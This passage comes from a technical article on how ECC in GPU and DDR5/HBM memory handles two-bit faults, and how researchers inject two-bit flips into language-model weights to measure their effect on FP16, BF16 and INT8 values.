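| One parity bit | Nothing, because the check passes | A weight with two wrong bits, and no warning |
| Correction-only code | Leaves both flips or adds a third | Two or three wrong bits, and no warning unless another code detects them |
| SECDED | Detects the pair | Normally nothing, because the job stops |
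| Symbol code, flips in one symbol | Repairs both | The correct weight |
| Symbol code, flips in two symbols | Usually detects the error, sometimes corrupts a third symbol | Normally nothing, occasionally wrong data without a warning |

A two-bit fault in a weight reaches the network undetected when the memory has no protection or only a parity bit, and in some cases when it has a correction-only code, but not when it has SECDED.

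### What NVIDIA GPUs do

Ko and colleagues say in one passage that the code protecting HBM on NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs corrects single errors, without mentioning detection, and in another they call it SECDED. Kim and colleagues report that most systems with HBM4, the newest generation, use the available check bits for CRC16, a checksum that detects errors but can't correct them.

NVIDIA's documents show that its GPUs detect two flipped bits. NVIDIA lists SECDED in its description of the H100, and its driver manual includes a message for double-bit errors. In an application note on memory errors, NVIDIA (2023) uses the term SECDED only for on-chip SRAM. For HBM, it describes the correction of single-bit errors and a recovery procedure for uncorrectable ones. Sullivan and colleagues, whose study NVIDIA published, treat SECDED as the existing code that their own code would replace.

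When Lin and colleagues provoked bit flips in an A6000 workstation GPU with ECC switched on, the GPU reported an uncorrectable double-bit error about once an hour and crashed. They assume that the code protects 16 bytes of data with one byte of check bits. That cannot be full SECDED, because eight check bits can cover at most 120 data bits and 16 bytes contain 128. Ko and colleagues describe a layout with two check bytes for every 32 bytes of data, which would be enough for SECDED. If the A6000 uses that layout, more pairs of flips would share a protected word than the 387 that Lin and colleagues counted.

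On the V100 and earlier GPUs, an uncorrectable error, such as a detected double bit flip, affected every program running at the time. Since the A100, NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have been designed to limit the damage to the program that encountered the bad data, which the company calls error containment. The driver terminates that program and lets the others continue. It also marks the affected page, a block of memory addresses, as unusable so that no program receives it again. Most of these errors no longer require an immediate GPU reset.

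At the next reset, the GPU replaces the whole memory row with a spare one and makes the page available again. This row remapping is permanent. Earlier GPUs had no spare rows and could only retire up to 64 pages. The A100 and H100 allow up to 512 remappings, with no more than eight for uncorrectable errors in any one bank. A GPU that needs more qualifies for replacement. The GPU follows the same procedure whether a particle or a worn-out driver caused the error, so a single particle strike can make it replace a healthy row.

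Containing an error ends the process serving the affected copy of the language model. An operator or an automatic system has to restart it, which reloads the weights and removes the wrong value. Containment can fail, and an uncontained error may affect every program on the GPU. The driver logs message 94 for a contained error and message 95 for an uncontained one. NVIDIA describes uncontained errors as rare but gives no rate. According to NVIDIA's *Supported GPUs*, containment is also available on Blackwell, the generation after the H100.

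Workstation GPUs such as the A6000 lack containment. Lin and colleagues found that these GPUs kept running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting a double-bit error, during which the running program could use the corrupted data. Their attack exploited this delay to gain control of the system. An accidental error could likewise affect a few computations, perhaps even a token or two from a small model, before the GPU stops.

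### On-die ECC in DDR5

Newer memory chips have their own error correction, called on-die ECC, which works before the data leave the chip. The processor's memory controller may then apply a second code, the system ECC, and the two can interfere with each other.

A DDR5 chip protects each 128 data bits with 8 check bits, which is enough to correct one flip but not to detect every pair of flips. *Improving Memory Reliability by Bounding DRAM Faults* (Criss, Bains and colleagues, 2020) explains that the chip sends the controller only the 128 data bits and does not signal whether it detected or corrected anything. If two bits flip, the syndrome may match a third bit, which the chip then inverts. If the syndrome matches no bit, the chip passes on the two wrong bits unchanged.

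Kim and colleagues cite an estimate that such a code turns about 45% of double errors into triple errors. A SECDED code in the controller then miscorrects about 55% of those triples. By this estimate, about a quarter of all double errors end in silent data corruption, even though SECDED alone would have detected every one of them. The corrupted data contain four wrong bits rather than two. The estimate does not apply to every DDR5 server, because many use symbol codes that can repair all the data from a failed chip.

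Criss and colleagues at Intel, Microsoft and SK Hynix proposed a way to limit the interference. Suppose a fault corrupts bits on data pins 0 and 1 of a chip, and the on-die code wrongly inverts a bit on pin 5. A system code that can repair half a chip could have corrected the original error, but may not be able to correct the new one, which spans both halves. They choose the columns of H so that several flips within one region can never produce the syndrome of a data bit in another region. Any miscorrection then stays in the damaged region or falls on the check bits, which never leave the chip. Kim and colleagues describe this as a rule that DDR5 enforces, whereas Criss and colleagues present it as a set of features that manufacturers may adopt.

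The method does not help if the check bits fail, because failed check bits can produce any syndrome. Scrubbing can then add errors, since each pass may write a new miscorrection into memory and single wrong bits can build up into pairs. Criss and colleagues suggest using the chip's own scrubbing only to count errors and leaving repairs to the memory controller.

### On-die ECC in HBM3

HBM2 had no on-die ECC. For HBM3, JEDEC, the body that sets memory standards, introduced a symbol code inside the memory. *What Designers Need to Know About HBM3* (Murdock, 2022) describes the layout of each read, which delivers 32 bytes of data in eight steps of 32 bits. The processor adds 16 check bits of its own, and the memory protects the resulting 272 bits with another 32. Ko and colleagues model these 304 bits as 17 data symbols and two check symbols, each 16 bits long. The code can repair any one symbol.

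A symbol is thus the same size as an FP16 or BF16 weight, and sixteen weights fill the 32 bytes. If each symbol consists of two consecutive bytes, every weight occupies a single symbol, because software normally stores 16-bit values at even addresses. The memory would then correct any two flips in a weight before the GPU received it.

But the boundaries may not line up this neatly, because designers choose symbols to match the parts of a chip that fail together, and these need not follow the order of the bytes. If a symbol combined two data pins over all eight steps of a read, it would contain only two bits of any one weight, and two random flips in that weight would share a symbol in one case out of 15. With four pins over four steps, the chance would be one in five. Murdock and Ko and colleagues give the size of a symbol but not which bits it contains, so it is uncertain whether HBM3 repairs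 most two-bit weight faults. Weights in other formats are not the same size as a symbol. An FP32 weight needs at least two symbols, so even in the best layout only about 48% of random pairs of flips would fall in the same one.

If the memory cannot correct a pair of flipped bits, the processor's code should still detect it. Ko and colleagues simulated HBM3's on-die code followed by CRC16, with a billion trials for each type of fault. When two flips fell anywhere in a block, the memory corrected 4.95% of cases, which is the probability (15/303) that the second flip lands in the same 16-bit symbol as the first. The processor detected all the rest. The memory corrected every pair of adjacent flips, so the simulation evidently never placed a pair across a symbol boundary.

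A failed sub-wordline driver can corrupt 32 bits of one read, two whole symbols and more than the on-die code can repair. In the simulation, each of the 32 bits flipped with a probability of one half. The memory corrected only about 0.003% of these faults, roughly the chance that one of the two symbols had no flips. The processor detected 99.996%, and about 0.001% became silent data corruption.

On-die ECC also misses errors that arise after the data leave its decoder. Kim and colleagues identify the vertical connections between the stacked chips and the wiring between the stack and the processor as sources of such errors. Only the processor's error-correcting code covers these. HBM3 also sends two signals with each read, showing whether the memory found no errors, corrected one, corrected several or left some uncorrected. These signals do not cover errors that occur on the way to the processor.

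### Where a silent two-bit fault is still realistic

Silent faults are easiest to explain when ECC is missing or switched off. Users may leave it off because it can take up memory. NVIDIA's *DRAM Error-Correcting Code Memory on the Platform*, part of the guide to its automotive computers, describes a SECDED code that uses one eighth of the memory for check bits when enabled. Without ECC, a single flip is as silent as a double flip and far more common, so these systems give little reason to study double flips instead of single ones.

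Error-correcting codes also cannot detect errors that occur before the hardware calculates the check bits, for example while a server copies a model to the GPU. The code then protects the wrong value, and every later read passes the check, whether the error changed one bit, two or many.

Some hardware detects two flipped bits without stopping the program. AMD's *Error Correction Code* (2023) describes a SECDED code in the HBM controller of its Versal chips that logs each error, but the interrupt that would alert the software is optional. Without the interrupt, a system could keep using the wrong weight even though the error was logged.

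Parity-protected SRAM gives a better reason to choose two flips, because parity detects one flip but misses two. According to NVIDIA's application note, some SRAM on its recent GPUs has only parity protection. The company does not specify which structures these are, but the H100's caches and registers have ECC, so the parity-only structures may not hold weights.

An ordinary computer with DDR5 memory and no system ECC is probably the closest match to the fault model. Kim and colleagues note that manufacturers often omit system ECC from cheap or low-power machines. The on-die code in these machines corrects single flips, which is why researchers inject two. By the estimate above, a little over half of all pairs would leave the chip as two wrong bits and the rest as three, and there would be no second code to detect either.

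## How a two-bit weight fault is injected

A program can inject a two-bit weight fault by reading a weight from a model already in memory, inverting two of its bits and writing the result back. Such experiments need no particle beam or failing memory chip.

### The mask

Fuengfusin and Tamukoh (2024), in *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling*, describe a corrupted weight with a formula that also serves for the two-bit fault:

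w′ = decode(encode(w) XOR m)

The function encode turns the weight w into its stored bits, and decode turns bits back into a number. The mask m is a string of zeros and ones as long as the stored weight. XOR ("exclusive or") inverts a bit wherever the mask has a 1 and leaves it alone wherever the mask has a 0. In a two-bit weight fault, m has exactly two ones. For the FP16 weight of 0.5 that became 1.5 in the opening example:

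- encode(0.5) = 0011100000000000
- m = 0000011000000000
- encode(0.5) XOR m = 0011111000000000, which decodes to 1.5

Applying the same mask a second time restores the original weight.

An n-bit weight has n(n − 1)/2 possible masks with two ones, and the ones are adjacent in n − 1 of them.

| Bits per weight | Two-bit masks | Masks with adjacent ones | Share adjacent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 7 | 1 in 4 |
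| 16 | 120 | 15 | 1 in 8 |
| 32 | 496 | 31 | 1 in 16 |

Each bit position in an n-bit weight belongs to n − 1 of the two-bit masks. A random two-bit fault in a 16-bit weight therefore flips the top exponent bit in 15 of 120 cases, or 12.5%, which is twice the rate for a random single-bit fault.

### The injection procedure

A language model consists mostly of a stack of similar blocks, each with several linear layers, the kind that multiply inputs by weights. Sun and colleagues inject two-bit faults into these layers as follows:

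1. Pick one of the model's blocks at random.
2. Pick a linear layer in that block.
3. Pick one weight in the layer by its row and column.
4. Pick two of the weight's bits at random and flip them.
5. Run one inference, such as the answer to one question, and record the output.
6. Flip the same two bits back.
7. Start again with a new location.

Step 6 prevents faults from accumulating and avoids reloading the whole model after every run. The procedure skips weights outside the linear layers, such as those in the table that converts tokens into numbers. Because some linear layers are much larger than others, the program must pick large layers more often to give every weight the same chance of selection.

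Researchers can attribute a changed answer to the fault only if the model otherwise gives the same answer every time. Chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, so Sun et al. and Huang et al. have the model always take the most likely token.

### Hooks and the timing of a fault

A program can't corrupt a computed value in advance, because the value doesn't exist until the network runs. Sun and colleagues therefore inject computational faults with a hook, a function that users can attach to a layer in PyTorch, a widely used neural network library. After the layer runs, the hook receives its output, flips one or two bits of one value and passes the altered output on. When the model writes a longer text, the hook acts only while the model computes one randomly chosen token. A flipped weight, by contrast, is used to compute every token until the program restores it.

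Huang and colleagues use hooks for weights too. Their tool, LLMFI, attaches a second kind of hook that runs just before a layer and corrupts one of its weights. This allows the tool to choose when the fault occurs. It divides an inference into three stages:

- In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt and stores intermediate results in the key-value cache, which it reuses for later tokens.
- In the first-token stage, the model processes the last token of the prompt with the help of this cache and produces the first token of its answer.
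- In the decode stage, it produces the remaining tokens one by one.

Prefill normally also produces the first token. LLMFI runs an extra pass to separate the two, so that researchers can distinguish damage to the stored context from damage to the first token. The Scheduler component triggers the hook only in the stage or at the decode step the user selects. The extra work makes inference about 10% to 15% slower. Huang and colleagues chose prefill for their double-flip test.

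It is less clear when such a fault ends. Huang and colleagues report separate results for each stage, but they also write that memory faults perturb weights "across the entire inference phase". If LLMFI restores the weight after the selected stage, the experiment resembles a brief error in a cached copy. If the flips remain, it resembles an HBM upset partway through an answer that persists.

Other researchers can use general tools instead of writing their own. *PyTorchFI*, by Mahmoud, Aggarwal and colleagues, is one that alters weights or computed values while a network runs. Using it takes as few as three lines of code, and it accepts user-defined error models, so a user could add a two-bit mask.

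PyTorchFI changes values in the network directly and does not model the hardware. The tool presented in *NVBitFI* works closer to the hardware, modifying a GPU program's instructions while the program runs, without access to its source code. In *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions*, Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2024) adapted both tools to study permanent faults, using NVBitFI to corrupt registers and the inputs and outputs of arithmetic units, and PyTorchFI to corrupt weights and layer outputs. Only the NVBitFI experiments could crash the program, because a corrupted register may hold a memory address instead of a weight. The NVBitFI experiments took about 96 hours on a workstation with one GPU, while the PyTorchFI experiments took about three hours on a cluster with more GPUs.

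The choice of tool also determines which copy of the weight is corrupted. Editing the weight in PyTorch changes the copy in the GPU's main memory, from which the hardware makes all the others. An instruction-level tool could instead corrupt the weight after the GPU has loaded it into a register, which would affect only the calculations that use that register.

### Where the two flips fall

Sun et al. and Huang et al. flip two randomly chosen bits of one weight, so all 120 two-bit masks for a 16-bit weight are equally likely. This suits a fault that damages bits regardless of their position, such as a failing driver that happens to flip only two bits of a weight. It suits a particle strike less well, because a strike tends to flip neighbouring cells and only one in eight random pairs is adjacent.

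In *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory*, Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues at the chip company AMD (2026) instead model a multi-cell upset as flips in two or three adjacent bits. Their main test flips the same bit positions in every number of a chosen array, mostly in values the network computes rather than in weights. This shows which positions are dangerous, but not how often a single damaged weight changes an answer. Adjacent flips also leave out faults that skip a cell or affect bits far apart.

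An adjacent pair of flipped bits can span two weights. Suppose a memory holds N 16-bit weights in a row, with neighbouring bits of the data in neighbouring cells. The row has 16N − 1 adjacent pairs, of which 15N lie inside a single weight. For large N, a pair placed at random falls within one weight about 15 times in 16. Otherwise, it hits the sign bit of one weight and the lowest mantissa bit of the next. The share of pairs within one weight is about 7 in 8 for 8-bit weights and 31 in 32 for 32-bit weights. None of these shares hold for interleaved memory.

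Two flips usually hit different weights unless they are close together. In a protected word with 64 data bits, 480 of the 2,016 pairs of data bits, or 24%, lie within one 16-bit weight. In the 256-bit blocks of GPU memory, 1,920 of 32,640 pairs, or 5.9%, do. The usual argument for injecting two flips is that ECC can't correct them, but this doesn't explain why both should be in the same weight. In a 256-bit block, the two-bit weight fault represents 5.9% of the uncorrectable pairs if the flips' positions are unrelated, and about 94% if the flips are adjacent.

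A researcher could simulate the other pairs by applying two masks, each containing a single 1, to two weights of the same word. Huang and colleagues leave such cases to future work because there are many more of them. PyTorch usually stores the weights that feed one output of a layer next to each other, so two corrupted neighbours, with errors Δ₁ and Δ₂ and inputs x₁ and x₂, would usually shift the same output by x₁ · Δ₁ + x₂ · Δ₂. These two terms can add up or partly cancel.

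### Bursts and bit error rates

Ma and Bloom don't fix the number of flips. Their power law for the length of a burst puts the share of strikes that flip exactly two neighbouring bits at

P(2) = 2^(−2.2) / 1.49 ≈ 0.218 / 1.49 ≈ 0.146

or about 15%. The divisor 1.49 is the sum of m^(−2.2) over every burst length m from 1 to 256 bits. The weights have 8 bits, so seven in eight two-bit bursts stay within one weight. Just under 13% of all strikes therefore flip two bits of one weight and nothing else.

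Ma and Bloom simulate many strikes before each test because they want to know how long a satellite can run before it has to reload its weights. Even at the lowest damage level they consider, one flipped bit in 10,000, their smallest network has about 14 wrong bits from five or six strikes. Their fault model fits unprotected, non-interleaved memory that accumulates damage over time. The simulation omits real clusters that spread across several rows or leave gaps between flipped cells. The exponent of 2.2 is also an assumption, so they repeated their tests with multi-bit shares from 10% to 40%.

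Experiments with a bit error rate set each bit of the mask to 1 with probability p, independently of the others, so they do not assume that errors come in bursts. Fuengfusin and Tamukoh use their formula this way. They apply rates of up to one in 1,000, but assume that other measures protect the top exponent bit of floating-point weights, which leaves 15 bits that can flip in a 16-bit weight. At the highest rate, 1.5% of weights have one wrong bit and about 0.01% have two, so fewer than one in a hundred damaged weights has a two-bit fault.

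If the simulation includes ECC, injecting flips at a set bit error rate can show how often two land in the same word and cannot be corrected. *Uncovering the Limits of ECCs in Vision Transformers* (Ahmadilivani, Roots and colleagues, 2026) injects random flips into both the weights and the check bits of image-recognition models. One of these models fills about 2.8 million protected words of 72 bits. At a bit error rate of one in 100,000, each run has about 2,000 flips, but on average only 0.7 words contain two of them. At ten times that rate, there are ten times as many flips and about a hundred times as many words with two flips, roughly 72.

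Modeling flips as independent is reasonable for SRAM at low voltage, where individual weak cells fail, but it leaves out any event that damages several cells together.

### How many injections are enough

No one can test every two-bit fault in a large model. A model with seven billion 16-bit weights has 840 billion possible faults, and the effect of each could vary by question. Sun and colleagues made over 13 million injections in about 4,800 GPU hours, or roughly 1.3 seconds each. At that speed, testing every fault on a single question would take one GPU about 35,000 years.

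Researchers therefore test a random sample. If a share p of n injected faults changes the answer, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

Sun and colleagues run 1,000 injections per question on multiple-choice and mathematics tasks. If 5% of the injections for a question led to a wrong answer, the margin of error on that rate would be about 1.4 percentage points. The margin hardly depends on the size of the model, but halving it takes four times as many injections.

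Comparing bit positions requires much larger samples. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) estimates a separate failure rate for each bit position in each layer, with a margin of error of one percentage point at 99% confidence. A simple random sample would need up to 16,600 injections for each estimate. A layer of 16-bit weights would then need up to about 265,000 injections for the 16 single flips and about two million for the 120 double flips. This may be one reason studies of double flips average over random pairs, or group results by the highest flipped bit, instead of giving a rate for every pair.

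Bires and colleagues reduce the number by taking the weight's value into account. For each bit position, they divide a layer's weights into ranges in which a flip changes the value by a similar amount. They then distribute the injections so that the number in range k is proportional to

W_k · √(r_k(1 − r_k))

Here W_k is the share of weights in range k, and r_k is a risk score between 0 and 1 based on how much the flip changes the value. A range with a score near 0 or 1 gets few injections, because nearly all its flips should have the same outcome. The estimated overall failure rate is the average of the ranges' measured rates, weighted by W_k.

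The method from Bires and colleagues took 79,426 injections on the weights of ResNet8, a small image classifier, while an earlier sampling method needed 753,050. Their estimates differed by less than 0.01 percentage points on average. Bires and colleagues tested only single-bit flips in 32-bit numbers, but their method should also work with two-bit masks because it needs only a rule for how a fault changes a value.

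The margin of error covers the choice of faults but not of questions. Sun and colleagues use sets of 100 questions from large benchmarks. With 1,000 faults per question, each set yields 100,000 runs, but more injections would not show whether other questions are more sensitive to faults.

When an experiment uses a bit error rate, each sample is a whole corrupted model tested on many images. Ahmadilivani and colleagues tested 400 to 1,000 corrupted models per setting, until the average accuracy varied by less than 1%. Fuengfusin and Tamukoh used ten per setting. For one image classifier, the accuracies had a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, so the average has a 95% margin of error of about 3.3 points. With that margin, ten samples can reveal a large effect but not a difference of one or two points.

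### One fault at a time

Sun and colleagues inject one fault per inference on the grounds that an inference is too short for a second fault to be likely. For weights, however, the relevant period is the time since the model was loaded, because a fault can persist from one inference to the next. Even over that period, a second fault is usually unlikely. At the rate of uncorrectable memory errors in Meta's H100s, a GPU that kept the same weights for a month would have about a 0.25% chance of even one such error.

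Defective hardware is the main exception, because its errors tend to recur quickly. If these errors went undetected, several weights could be wrong at once, and single-fault experiments would probably underestimate the damage.

An injection experiment also measures only the probability of a wrong answer once a fault is present. To estimate how often users would receive wrong answers, an operator would have to combine that probability with the rate of undetected two-bit faults and the number of requests served before each fault disappears. If 5% of injected faults change an answer and a faulty weight remains in place for 1,000 similar requests, each fault would cause about 50 wrong answers on average. Many faults would probably cause none, while a few caused hundreds.

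## What one flip and two flips do to a stored number

Whether a fault can change a network's answer depends first on how much it changes the weight. Two flips can change a weight by a fraction of a percent or multiply it by a million, depending on which bits they hit and whether those bits held 0 or 1.

### Flips in the sign and the mantissa

Flipping the sign bit turns a weight w into −w, an error of 2|w|. A flip in the mantissa adds or removes one binary fraction. If k counts the mantissa bits from the left, starting at 1, the new weight is

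w′ = w · (1 ± 2^(−k) / 1.m)

with a plus if the bit was 0 and a minus if it was 1. Because 1.m is at least 1, one mantissa flip changes a weight by at most half, as Ko and colleagues derive. Two mantissa flips add their effects and change it by at most three quarters, for example from 1 to 1.75. Even if every mantissa bit flipped, the error would be smaller than the weight itself. *Exploiting Data Representation for Fault Tolerance* (2013) makes the same argument for 64-bit numbers, which have 52 mantissa bits.

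Many of the 52 mantissa bits in a 64-bit number have little effect on its value. *Relative error due to a single bit-flip in floating-point arithmetic* (2013) calculates that more than half of random single flips in a 64-bit number change it by less than one part in a million. The 16-bit formats have no bits with so small an effect. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit changes an FP16 weight by about 0.05% to 0.1% and a BF16 weight by about 0.4% to 0.8%.

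### Flips in the exponent

Number the exponent bits from p = 0 for the lowest. Bit p contributes 2^p to the stored exponent e, so a flip from 0 to 1 adds 2^p to e, and a flip from 1 to 0 subtracts it. The weight contains the factor 2^(e − bias), which gives

- w′ = w · 2^(+2^p) for a flip from 0 to 1
- w′ = w · 2^(−2^p) for a flip from 1 to 0

The factor grows rapidly with p. Flipping the lowest exponent bit doubles or halves the weight. Flipping the top exponent bit multiplies or divides the weight by 65,536 (2^16) in FP16, where p = 4, and by about 3.4 × 10^38 (2^128) in BF16, where p = 7.

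The direction of a flip matters as much as its position. A flip from 1 to 0 shrinks the weight, so the error can never exceed |w|. At worst, the layer behaves as if the weight were missing, which usually matters little in a sum of thousands of products. A flip from 0 to 1 can cause an error larger than |w|. Mubarik and colleagues saw the same asymmetry when they fixed the lowest exponent bit of FP16 values in a network. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, rose 30-fold when the bit was stuck at 1 in 5% of the values, but the effect was benign when the bit was stuck at 0.

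In trained networks, the exponent bits are fairly predictable before a flip. *UniCASE* (Hassan and Rehman, 2026) found that, in three image-recognition models, the weights clustered around zero and the highest exponent bits hardly varied. Language models show a similar pattern. *ZipServ* (2026) reports that seven of the 256 possible BF16 exponents account for more than 95% of the weights in several leading models, and *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) found that only about 40 occur.

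Any weight between −2 and 2 has a 0 in its top exponent bit, because e is then no larger than the bias, which is 01111 in FP16 and 01111111 in BF16. Flipping that bit can therefore only enlarge the weight. If the bit stays 0, the weight stays between −2 and 2 however many other bits flip, so only the top exponent bit can cause an enormous error.

Fuengfusin and Tamukoh point out that this no longer holds for weights of 2 or more. Their top exponent bit is already 1, and several of the bits below it may be 0. In an FP32 weight of exactly 2, flipping any one of three other exponent bits could raise the value to 131,072 or more.

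### Reinforcement and cancellation

If two exponent bits p and q flip, their factors multiply:

w′ = w · 2^(±2^p ± 2^q)

Each sign is a plus if the bit was 0 and a minus if it was 1. Two flips in the same direction reinforce each other, and two in opposite directions cancel only partly, because the higher bit always changes e by more than the lower one. Cancellation is strongest when the two bits are adjacent. The lower flip then halves the higher bit's change in e, which replaces the factor with its square root.

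FP16 stores a weight of 0.02 as 1311/65,536, the nearest value it can represent. The bits are 0 01001 0100011111, with spaces between the sign, exponent and mantissa. The exponent 01001 is 9 in decimal.

| Bits flipped | New exponent bits | Change in e | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 01001 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 14 | 11001 | +16 | 1,311 |
| 13 | 00001 | −8 | 0.000078 |
| 12 | 01101 | +4 | 0.32 |
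| 14 and 13 | 10001 | +8 | 5.12 |
| 14 and 12 | 11101 | +20 | 20,976 |
| 14 and 11 | 11011 | +18 | 5,244 |
| 14 and 10 | 11000 | +15 | 655.5 |
| 13 and 10 | 00000 | −9 | 0.000017 |

Flipping bit 14 alone multiplies the weight by 65,536. If bit 13 also flips, from 1 to 0, it cancels most of that increase and the weight becomes 5.12. If bit 12 flips instead, from 0 to 1, the weight grows by another factor of 16. With an input of 0.1, the layer's output would shift by about 0.5 if bits 14 and 13 flipped, and by about 2,100 if bits 14 and 12 flipped.

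The formula doesn't hold for the last row, where it predicts 0.000039. The actual result is smaller because an exponent of all zeros removes the implied leading 1 from the mantissa, but both values are practically zero for a network.

In FP16, flipping bit 13 along with bit 14 causes a smaller error than flipping bit 14 alone if the weight's magnitude is at least 1/128 (about 0.0078) but less than 2, because bit 13 is then 1 and flipping it lowers the exponent. Below 1/128, bit 13 is 0, and flipping it too makes the error larger. A weight of 0.002 becomes about 131 if only bit 14 flips, but about 33,600 if both do. If a layer's weights were normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, about 70% of them would be large enough for the second flip to reduce the error.

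*Exploiting Data Representation for Fault Tolerance* considers flips from 1 to 0 and correctly argues that more of them would only shrink a value further, but a random pair can also include flips from 0 to 1. Mubarik and colleagues found that when two or three adjacent bits flip near the boundary between harmless and harmful mantissa bits, the highest flipped bit determines the damage. That rule does not extend to the top of an FP16 exponent, where flipping bit 14 alone turns 0.02 into 1,311 but flipping bits 14 and 13 together turns it into 5.12.

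A second flip outside the exponent does little to offset a flip of bit 14, the top exponent bit. If the sign bit also flips, 0.02 becomes −1,311. If one mantissa bit flips instead, the result lies between 1,055 and 1,823. Sun and colleagues group double flips by the highest flipped bit, so they count a pair that hits the sign and the top exponent bit as a sign-bit fault. That probably explains why the sign bit appears as a cause of garbled output in their double-flip results but not their single-flip results.

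### Infinity and "not a number"

Some weights need two flips to become infinite. In FP16, 0.5 has the exponent 01110. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11110, and the weight becomes 32,768. If the lowest exponent bit flips too, the exponent becomes 11111, and the weight becomes infinite because its mantissa is zero. A weight of 0.75 has the same exponent but a nonzero mantissa, so the same two flips turn it into "not a number" (NaN).

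A single flip cannot turn a weight between −1 and 1 into a NaN, because a NaN's exponent is all ones and the weight's exponent contains at least two zeros. A weight between 1 and 2 in magnitude has only one zero in its exponent, the top bit, so flipping that bit produces a NaN. *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (2025) reports this effect in networks with sigmoid-type activation functions, which can cap a huge number but not a NaN. Almost all the errors from flips of the top exponent bit occurred in parameters between 1 and 2 in magnitude, which had turned into NaN.

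*An Investigation on Inherent Robustness of Posit Data Representation* (Alouani, Ben Khalifa and colleagues, 2021) reports that more than 4% of single flips in FP32 numbers produced NaN in its tests. The share would be much lower in a typical network, because few weights have a magnitude of 1 or more.

Two flips can turn a weight between −1 and 1 into infinity or NaN if its exponent has exactly two zero bits. In FP16, these weights have magnitudes of 0.25 to 1, 0.0625 to 0.125, or about 0.0039 to 0.0078. For each such weight, exactly one of the 120 possible pairs of flips has this effect. About 15% of the weights in the bell-curve example fall in these ranges, so roughly one random double flip in 800 would produce infinity or NaN. Most of the danger from double flips therefore comes from very large finite weights.

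An infinite or NaN weight produces a NaN even when its input is zero, because floating-point rules define zero times either value as NaN. Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, whereas a finite wrong weight adds no error when its input is zero. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* describes how infinite and NaN values spread through a language model's attention and feed-forward layers. A large finite weight can also lead to these values by causing an overflow. If the hardware stores outputs in FP16, multiplying a weight of 32,768 by an input of 2 exceeds the format's limit of 65,504.

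### The same flips in BF16

In BF16, a second flip that partly cancels the first still leaves a harmfully large value. Flipping the top exponent bit of 0.5 gives 2^127, or about 1.7 × 10^38. If the next exponent bit flips too, the result is 2^63, or about 9.2 × 10^18. A weight of 0.02 becomes about 6.8 × 10^36 with one flip and about 3.7 × 10^17 with both. The first flip multiplies each value by 2^128, and the second again reduces that factor to its square root, 2^64.

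This applies to almost all BF16 weights that matter. Hassan and Rehman note that magnitudes from 2^(−15) up to 2 share the leading exponent bits 0111 in BF16 and FP32. The three bits after the top one are all 1, so flipping one of them along with the top bit causes a smaller error than flipping the top bit alone, but the result is still at least 2^64 times the original weight. Flipping the top and lowest exponent bits of 0.5 produces infinity, as it does in FP16.

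Flips have less extreme effects in eight-bit floating-point formats because the exponents are shorter. Ko and colleagues describe two common formats, with four and five exponent bits. For ordinary values, flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a weight by 256 in the first format and by 65,536 in the second. If the next bit also flips, from 1 to 0, the factors fall to 16 and 256.

### How often a fault hits the top exponent bit

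A random pair of flips hits any given bit of an n-bit weight with probability 2/n, because n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs include it. That is twice the 1/n probability for a single flip, or 12.5% instead of 6.25% for the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight. This is the main reason a random double flip is more dangerous than a single one. Two of the 15 adjacent pairs (13.3%) include the top exponent bit, one with the sign bit and the other with the next exponent bit.

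The table shows how often each fault turns a weight of 0.02 into a value with a magnitude above 100.

| Fault in a weight of 0.02 | Hits the top exponent bit | Magnitude above 100 in FP16 | Magnitude above 100 in BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random flip | 6.25% | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| Random pair | 12.5% | 11.7% | 12.5% |
| Adjacent pair | 13.3% | 6.7% | 13.3% |

For this weight in FP16, adjacent double flips are hardly more dangerous than single flips, because in one of the two adjacent pairs that include the top exponent bit, the flips largely cancel each other out. In BF16, both of those pairs are catastrophic. If real double flips are mostly adjacent, an FP16 experiment with random pairs will overestimate the danger to weights of this size, but a BF16 experiment will not.

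Two random bit flips are also more likely than one to change the exponent. In FP16, one flip changes it 31% of the time and two flips change it 54% of the time. In BF16, the rates are 50% and 77%.

Going from one flip to two raises the average error by a larger factor than it raises the probability of a large error. For 0.02 stored in FP16, the mean error is about 82 over all 16 single flips and about 348 over all 120 pairs, more than four times as large. Half of the mean for pairs comes from the single pair that turns the weight into 20,976. Alouani and colleagues compared single and double flips in FP32 numbers using average relative error, and found larger errors overall with two flips. Such an average mainly reflects a few extreme cases and is a poor guide to the typical fault.

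In *Model Driven Analysis of Faulty IEEE-754 Scalars*, Elliott, Hoemmen and Mueller calculate that a random flip in a 64-bit number causes a large relative error only about 10% of the time. They criticize fault-injection research for paying little attention to how rare large errors are. An experiment that averages over random flips therefore mainly tests how a program copes with small errors.

### Why integer formats limit the damage

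INT8 usually stores negative numbers in two's complement, where the top bit counts as −128 and the others as 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. With b_k for bit k, the stored value is

q = −128 · b₇ + Σ b_k · 2^k, for k from 0 to 6

Each flip adds or subtracts the bit's place value, whatever the other bits are. One flip therefore moves q by at most 128 steps, and two flips move it by at most 128 + 64 = 192. For example, 84 is stored as 01010100. Flipping the top two bits gives 10010100, which is −128 + 16 + 4 = −108, a change of 192 steps.

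In small values, from −64 to 63, the top two bits are always equal, so flipping both changes the value by only 64. For example, 20 becomes −44, whereas flipping only the top bit gives −108.

*From Arithmetic to Logic* (Bacellar, Chemudupati et al., 2026) describes integer errors as additive and floating-point exponent errors as multiplicative. One random flip in an 8-bit integer causes a root-mean-square error of about 52 steps. If every bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a random pair of flips raises the error by about 41%, to about 74 steps. Two exponent flips can instead multiply each other's effect.

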